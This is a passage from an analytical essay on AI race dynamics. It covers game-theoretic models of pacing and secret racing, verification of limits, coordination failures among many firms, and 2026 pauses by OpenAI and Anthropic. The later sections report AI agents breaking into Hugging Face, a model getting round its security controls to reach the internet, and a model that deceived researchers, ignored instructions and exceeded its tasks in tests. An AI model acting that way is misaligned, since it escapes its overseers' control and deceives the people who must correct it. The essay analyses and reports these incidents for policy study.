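Even then, the companies may not slow down if they wait too long. A pause does not make existing models safe, so the danger continues until the safety threshold rises to the models' level. If the threshold is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing to keep its lead. High risk therefore supports restraint best when the companies are still close to a safe level.

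Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, since racing companies pull away from the threshold more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first.

Racing may still be an equilibrium. In the example, where the disaster rate rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium if *g* rises from one half to about two thirds. If the disaster rate rose only half as steeply, both racing and pacing would remain equilibria no matter how close safety research came to the companies' top speed, and the companies would still need a way to move from racing to pacing.

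Two assumptions make pacing look easier than it is likely to be: that both companies know exactly where the threshold is, and that it advances at the same speed whatever they do. If one company believes its models are still safe and the other disagrees, the first will see no reason to slow down, and the second may wrongly treat its failure to do so as a breach.

### Models that rivals cannot see

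Companies often use a new AI model internally before they release it. In an extension of the formal model, each advance earns profit and creates danger, but the rival sees it only after a lag *L*. A company that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever, so late punishment never erases the gain.

Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit *L*\*, at which secret racing earns as much as pacing. The formula requires a ceiling on the disaster rate, which the earlier example lacks, so the limits below assume a constant disaster rate above the threshold and keep the example's other values.

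| Disaster rate per unit of time | *L*\* if one unit is ten years | *L*\* if one unit is one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 11 months | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2.0 years | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 6.1 years | 7.3 months |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit |

Above the upper cutoff the lag stops mattering, because racing is too dangerous to pay even in secret.

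The last column is closer to the AI industry. It assumes that companies' profits would grow 2.7-fold a year in a mutual race; OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold. Because internal use lasts weeks to months, the lag could easily be long enough to rule out pacing. Companies could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress early, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

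The extension also treats a model as harmless until its release. But if companies let agents work on their own research and computer systems, some of the danger occurs while the model is still hidden.

Faster news about a rival's moves can help, though it does not always. The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop only permanently. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would add less to profit than to danger, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If detection is slow enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

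Suppose each company suspects that its rival might never stop. An agreement to stop on the same date then fails if detection is fast, because each company does better to continue briefly and check that the other has stopped. If detection is even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

In one example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A joint stop fails once the average detection lag falls below 2.3 times the average time to disaster, but stopping first is worthwhile only when the lag is below 0.56 times the average time to disaster. Neither option works between those thresholds, so slightly better monitoring could do harm where trust is low and stopping is permanent. The problem is probably smaller for an insurer, which can restore human review, watch its rival for a few months and then drop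 the review again.

### What an inspector would have to see

Training a leading AI model takes a lot of equipment and time, which gives inspectors something to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners had declared their computing work accurately and that nobody was running hidden data centres.

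The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers develop them much further. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies likewise said in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI.

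A limit on autonomy leaves fewer physical traces. Measurements of power use or chip activity would not show whether a person must approve a payment at the claims desk. The system might also need far fewer than thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses programs that classify what a model is being used for, similar to the filters companies use to catch misuse. Such a program might detect an agent at work, but it could not detect whether somebody had approved the agent's plan.

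An inspector would instead have to check the AI's decisions where they take effect. At the insurer, this means examining a complete list of payments and refusals, with a record of who approved each one and when. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If the insurer secretly skips review on 5% of its claims, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a sample can't include claims that are missing from the list, so the inspector would also need bank records or customer complaints to check that no agent was deciding claims outside the declared system.

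Approval records can also be false or meaningless, but staff numbers are harder to fake. Reviewing 100,000 claims a year at ten minutes each takes about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time handlers, so an insurer with three handlers cannot be reviewing them all properly. Planted errors would test whether the reviewers were paying attention. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and an approval log would have recorded each one as reviewed.

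An inspection every three months would be frequent enough for the two insurers in most of the cases calculated above. Their larger problem is that neither would let a competitor read its customers' files, though a regulator or a shared auditor could examine them instead. Frequent inspection matters more when a single action can decide a contest. Training a stronger model takes months, but a firm that already has a capable model can change its settings in minutes to let it act without approval.

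AI developers have begun to adopt limits on both the training and the use of their models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The company will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

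The waiting period is harder to verify. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains what auditors would have to establish for a rule of this kind. They would have to tell the company's internal computing work apart from its work for customers and confirm that none of the internal work used the restricted model. They would also have to check that the company was not bringing in research done through its own public products or a competitor's. Finally, they would have to account for all of its computing power, because hidden computers could defeat almost any such limit. For a limit on training, the main task is to make sure that no unmonitored computers are training a model.

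Lifland also argues that delaying training is much less effective if research on better methods continues at full speed. The improvements pile up unused and can produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. A limit on training may therefore slow progress less than a limit on research, even though it is easier to check.

Even a verified waiting period would not limit a model's autonomy after the period ended. A rule that let a new model help with research only as a tool would require everything on Lifland's list. Auditors would also have to see who had approved each experiment before it ran.

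## Why restraint is harder with many actors

Two insurers can watch each other and respond if either deploys autonomous agents. If one of a hundred firms deploys them, the other 99 may not notice, and if they punish it by deploying agents too, they also harm each other. With many firms, each one's restraint may also contribute less to everyone's safety, depending on how their efforts combine.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

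Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways that separate efforts can produce a shared benefit. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city's defences. Under the *sum* rule, the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work. Under the *weakest-link* rule, attackers climb over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful builder. Under the *best-shot* rule, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

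A shared hazard from autonomous agents falls between the first two. Suppose each firm's agents have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

| Firms using agents | Chance of disaster | Reduction if one of them holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 20 | 18% | 0.83 points |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 points |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05 points |

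With five firms, the risks almost add up, as under the sum rule. With 300, a disaster is so likely that one firm's restraint barely reduces the risk, much as under the weakest-link rule. Restraint has less effect with more firms because the disaster can occur only once. If each firm's agents did separate damage, one firm's restraint would prevent the same amount of harm however many others deployed agents.

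The same arithmetic can give each firm more reason to hold back when others do. Suppose the disaster would cost each of 100 firms $1 billion, and agents earn each firm an extra $5 million a year after deducting the cost of its own accidents. A firm that deployed alone would add $10 million to its own expected loss, so it holds back. If the other 99 have deployed, it adds only $3.7 million, so it deploys too. Deploying becomes worthwhile once 69 others have done so. Universal restraint and universal deployment are therefore both stable, as in a stag hunt, although under universal deployment each firm gains $5 million and expects to lose $634 million.

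Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little under all three rules, but the shortfall is smallest under the weakest-link rule and largest under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a builder who neglects the lowest stretch of wall weakens his own protection and can't rely on his neighbours to make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest wall counts, so everyone can wait for somebody else to build it. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

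The main danger under the weakest-link rule is therefore that one participant finds care unusually burdensome, or that the others suspect it does, rather than that participants free ride. This danger grows with the number of participants. If each independently has a 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 23% with five participants and 99% with 100.

### Careless partners

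A careful firm can still be harmed by its partners' carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled this problem with airlines. An airline can pay to screen its own passengers' checked bags, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt or London.

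In their example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb exploding on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. The expected costs are as follows, with airline A's first.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **A does not screen** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

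If B screens, A saves 15 by screening too. If B doesn't, screening costs A 5 more than it saves, because a bomb transferred from B might destroy A's plane anyway. So either both screen or neither does.

The number of actors matters much more when one failure can reach everyone. A bomb explodes on one plane, but a computer virus can infect a whole network. Kunreuther and Heal's formulas give the most a firm would pay for protection if no other firm had any. If all the others were protected, it would pay up to 200 in every case.

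| Number of firms | Airline bomb | Computer virus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 100 | 181 | Less than 0.01 |

An insurer that pays for human review still loses its payments if a rival's agents corrupt their shared payment network and bring it down, so it has less reason to pay for that review.

One firm going without protection can lead all the others to drop it. In a network of ten firms where protection costs 185, each firm wants it only if all the others have it. If one firm drops it, protection is worth only 180 to each of the others, so they drop it too. At a cost of 150, the remaining firms keep their protection if two firms go without it, but not if a third does.

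A coalition can reverse the process. If protection costs 150, seven of the ten firms would have to adopt it together, and the other three would then follow out of self-interest. Each of the seven would then pay 150 instead of expecting to lose about 690, so they need coordination more than subsidies. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) show in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest coalition able to tip the rest into adopting protection is also the cheapest. But if protection costs 185, the coalition would need nine of the ten firms, which is hardly easier to arrange than a common rule.

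Careful firms can also refuse to deal with careless ones. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and have its members reject bags from airlines that don't comply. A payment network could similarly disconnect insurers whose agents act without review. This works only if the careless firm needs the connection and the others can tell that it is careless.

Liability is harder to apply when many agents interact than when one firm's mistake has an obvious victim. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag, and tracing a corrupted payment to one of many agents could be just as difficult. Varian adds that making a careless party pay for all the damage does not work in general under the weakest-link rule, because everyone needs to be careful and a victim that expects full compensation has no reason to be. He recommends holding parties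 liable only if they fall below a standard of due care.

### Groups that fall to the lowest effort

In experiments, large groups often fail to coordinate even when nobody can gain by defecting. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), players chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player's earnings depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. In a later version with the same structure, everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

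All seven groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest choice after the third round and stayed there, while 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber combined these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows the outcomes by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
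|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help explain the effect of group size. If the others choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 makes sense when there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A player in a pair therefore needs to be only 50% sure that their partner will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 must be about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

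Weber got some large groups to cooperate by starting with two players and slowly adding others until there were 12. Several groups kept choosing high numbers, some as high as 7, when newcomers had seen how the group played before they joined. Every group ended up at 1 if newcomers had not seen this or if all 12 players started together. An agreement to limit agents might therefore work better if a few firms started it and admitted others once it had a track record.

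More time may also help actors coordinate. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* describes a 1998 experiment in which one of six groups coordinated on the best outcome over 10 rounds, but five of six did when they played for longer.

Unlike these players, rival firms can negotiate, sign contracts and exclude a careless member. But they also face a temptation that the experiments left out, because an insurer that deploys agents alone may profit by taking its rivals' customers. In the experiments, a player who chose 1 while everyone else chose 7 earned less than they would have by choosing 7 too.

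### When one optimist is enough

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether an action would help. If any of them can take the action alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

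In the paper's model, each person estimates the action's value with a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action would do good. The chance that at least one person acts is 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. If good and bad actions are equally common, and their values are typically about as large as the errors in people's estimates, each of four people should act only when they estimate the action's value at more than 1. In the example, this threshold cuts the chance of the harmful action from 50% to 9%. It does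 little harm, because a good action with a value of 1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs every party's consent, because the party most pessimistic about it can block it. A pact on AI agents that requires unanimity could therefore fail even when nearly everyone rightly supports it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the case for conformity and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The objection is strongest for actions that people can undo. If an insurer mistakenly lets agents decide claims, it can bring back its human handlers. The objection is weaker when a developer publishes a dangerous agent, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

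### Safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study which behaviour spreads if developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Their model has the same basic structure as the online race that Fernández Domingos and Han later ran with human players. Unsafe developers skip costly precautions and advance *s* times as fast as safe ones, but a disaster wipes out their winnings with probability *p*. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

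In a short race, only the final prize matters. Two unsafe developers share it *s* times as quickly as two safe ones, so safety is better for the pair if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so safe behaviour spreads without outside help only if *p* exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between the two thresholds, developers copy each other's unsafe behaviour and all end up worse off.

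With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Developers in each race | Unsafe is better for the group | Safe is better, but unsafe spreads | Safe spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 5 | Below 33% | 33% to 94% | Above 94% |
| 10 | Below 33% | 33% to 98% | Above 98% |

Adding developers widens the middle range, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins. In Gan's model, total risk also rises with the number of companies. Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule helps only in the middle range, because it is unnecessary above that range and holds back useful progress below it.

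That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The model counts only the developers' payoffs, which is why a 30% risk of disaster can fall in the range where rules do harm. If each disaster harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the developers, and the model counted that harm, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%.

Inspection has little effect in a short race, because a developer caught skipping precautions loses only that round's income and can still win the prize. To deter this, a penalty would have to affect the prize. In a very long race, everyday income matters more than the prize, so the chance of being caught becomes important and speed stops mattering. Developers can then be more careful than is best for them as a group. In Han and colleagues' example, precautions cost a safe developer half of its usual income. Without inspections, unsafe development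 pays better for the group at any risk below 50%, but developers that start safe and copy their rivals have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk reaches 25%. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between 25% and 50%, though the objection about outsiders applies to this too.

These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks. A regular grid, where each developer has four neighbours, changed almost nothing. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer in both short and long races. Regulators might therefore be able to influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, the finding comes from simulations, and this approach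 would not help against a developer that ignores that minority.

### An agent that anyone could download

In November 2025, the programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that can control a user's computer and operate other apps with little direction. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026), it collected 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in 60 days. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, but few programs have attracted so much interest so quickly.

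Some firms restricted or banned the AI agent OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes startup founder Jason Grad, who told his 20 employees to keep it off all company hardware. A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their regular work laptops. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, lists Google and South Korea's Naver among the firms that banned it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the bans to fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour.

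Companies imposed these bans mostly to protect themselves, and the bans could not stop OpenClaw from spreading elsewhere. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and promised to keep OpenClaw open source through a foundation, according to Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. Even if OpenAI had wanted to withdraw OpenClaw, people could have kept using the copies they had.

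Firms also could not be sure of keeping such agents out of their own systems. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a French guide for security chiefs, warns that employees may adopt OpenClaw whether or not their employer approves. By October 2026, employees were increasingly connecting personal agents to company systems, often without permission, according to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026). An agent on an employee's own computer can reach work files through saved passwords or linked accounts, so a careful firm can still be exposed by less careful employees.

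Some companies have refused such connections. ClawBeat reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse because it did not identify itself as a bot. Others are looking for safer ways to adopt agents. *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era* (Chaudhary, 2026) presents guardrails as the requirement for using agents in business. The early bans may therefore have been a pause until better controls arrived, as with the firms that wait for agents to improve before cutting human review.

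### Local harms and strong defenders

Careless use of an agent sometimes harms only one person. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes an agent whose mistakes exposed its own user's data. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, August 2026) reports that an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. Neither harm spread to other firms. Against harms like these, a firm's restraint prevents just as much damage when a hundred other firms are careless, because its own agents would have caused separate damage.

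The least careful actor may be a large and skilled one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the leading developers. A rule limited to a few large companies could have covered that attack, but it would have missed most users of OpenClaw.

Defence can also follow the best-shot rule. If one company finds a flaw in widely used payment software and publishes a repair, every insurer can install it. Suppose a shared defence like this stopped nine out of ten disasters, cutting each firm's chance of causing one from 1% to 0.1% in the first example of 100 firms. The total risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%, whereas one firm's restraint would reduce it by only 0.37 percentage points. A careful firm with the skill to improve the common defence might therefore do far more good that way than by giving up agents.

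But Hirshleifer expects people to underprovide this kind of effort most, because each firm can wait for another to do the work. In Varian's model, the actor that gains most relative to its costs does all of it, such as a bank that would lose more than anyone else if the payment network failed. The repair also protects only those who install it, so careless actors remain a problem. And if finding flaws before attackers do requires highly capable agents, the strongest defender cannot protect the others without developing and using such agents itself.

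## AI developers that slowed down or withheld systems

Companies that build agents have more to lose by falling behind than an insurer, which can give up agents and still buy them later. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back in 2026. A developer can limit the speed of its research, the release of its models, or what its models may do without a person's approval. Withholding a finished model loses sales at once but lets researchers carry on with the next one, while a company that stops a training run may not lose sales until months later, when the model would have gone on sale.

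### Google before ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in small, restricted tests. Two of the researchers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left that year and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and also held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days.

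Google had been cautious about releasing a chatbot, but it announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, 16 weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude the same month. All three companies had the technology, and OpenAI, the least hesitant, decided for the others that it would be released, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

Google also had commercial reasons for holding back its chatbot. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told employees in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's. His concern proved justified when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. While no rival offered a chatbot, Google had little to gain by risking its search business on one. ChatGPT threatened that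 business directly, which made holding back riskier than releasing a chatbot.

Google remained among the leading developers despite the delay, and its best model was nearly level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in spring 2026. But few companies have Google's money and computing power, and a smaller developer that waited as long might not have recovered.

### Safety policies with an exit

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, and the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

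Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards block 50%. OpenAI's policy would let it lower its own safeguards to just above 50% if it judged that this added little to the total risk. Two companies that both followed such a policy could not lower each other's standards, because neither could weaken its safeguards first. This is still a weakest-link problem, because a third developer with no such policy could lower the standard for both.

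Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. The revised policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

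The condition that Anthropic be in the lead has some theoretical support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading company can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. The condition may rarely apply in practice, because the top developers are so close together, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. That June, Anthropic again argued that a pause by one company would mostly give another the lead.

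### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's policy was first seriously tested that summer. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face. Separately, the company found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework classes that ability as a "Critical" risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point to work on safeguards.

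Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, after meeting new security requirements. According to Fortune, the company had never before paused development over safety. A written policy can therefore bind a leading developer at least briefly, though OpenAI also had good selfish reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies.

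New monitoring will probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week training pause did. Programs now monitor the models' internal activity and tool use, and staff must halt suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes if they cannot rule out that it is malicious. Deutscher estimates the extra computing at about 20% of what the monitored work uses, an expense that will last as long as the monitoring does. This monitoring is closer to oversight of agents than the pause was, although programs do most of it.

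OpenAI also restricted access to its model Astra. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that the release had already slipped by some weeks and that, at first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, got full access to the model's hacking capabilities. Other customers could soon buy Astra without those capabilities, so OpenAI kept most of the revenue.

Within days of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a second "pause" at the same time, unrelated to safety. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had left it short of computing power. A company short of computing power may lose less by stopping a training run, because it can use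 some of the chips to serve paying customers.

OpenAI halted work again on September 20, after a model got around its security controls and reached the internet. This broader halt covered all training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

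On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

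OpenAI's decision to withhold this agent bears more directly on autonomy than its other decisions in these months, but it is doubtful evidence of restraint. A company that cared only about profit might have withheld it too, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI also gave up little, since it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

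### What one company can do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since roughly the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly trained agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two to study today's models before they reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

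Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company lets *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

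Anthropic's plan included one step it would take alone, but the steps that would slow the company down depended on others. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer whether it wanted a slower race or only wanted to look responsible, so the plan is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a pause by a single AI developer raises little concern under American competition law because the relevant rules deal with agreements between companies. Competition between developers, however, makes this kind of restraint the hardest to sustain. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The others would then pause work on similar models until somebody had investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk of such a scheme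 depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covered many competitors at once. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of making the terms law.

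The companies gave up little by signing the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves, and Trump used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed because the Accord does not limit it. The Accord is also only morally binding, so it does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will cheat.

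The use of embedded evaluators did spread. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees embedded access and the right to publish reports that the company can redact narrowly but cannot veto. In mid-November, about two months after Amodei's essay, OpenAI matched the idea by announcing agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Anthropic's example may not have been decisive, because the Accord had also encouraged such steps and OpenAI had its own incidents to answer for.

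A company that lets in evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to turn away customers or stop a training run. Evaluators are mainly useful because they can reveal secret racing long before a model's release, which makes restraint that requires bigger sacrifices possible later. Redactions and delays would weaken this benefit if they hid the evidence a rival needed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while Anthropic invited METR. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's research, which counts somewhat against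 this comparison, but it cannot make Anthropic act on its findings.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Anthropic announced limits that slowed its own research. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its security has not improved enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also recently paused general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one.

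Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during the delay and moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Some of those repairs would have been worth making anyway, so the company benefited from the delay even though it lost time.

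The second limit is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety research but not to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait probably sets Anthropic back by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the company loses just over two days of progress. If it makes research twice as fast, the company loses seven. The delay therefore grows as AI gets better at research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

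Amodei recommends a longer, legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. If a model speeds up research by 20%, that wait would delay progress by 10 to 15 days. The difference between the two waits suggests how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept without a common rule, though the company calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Neither wait comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even if each new model delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, it would take 26 models to delay progress by a year.

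OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They present these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI keeps improving. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

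OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, a Chinese report (苏, 2026), gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. At around 0.76, a model began solving hard mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects models that score 0.68 to 0.70 to have abilities that nobody can yet foresee.

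A limit on perplexity would be hard to enforce. Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and later training can improve a model in ways the score may not reflect. The limit also would not restrict what an agent may do without approval.

The main limits that the two companies adopted between August and November were as follows.

| Company | What it held back | Kind of limit | How long |
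|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some of Astra's training | Research speed | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
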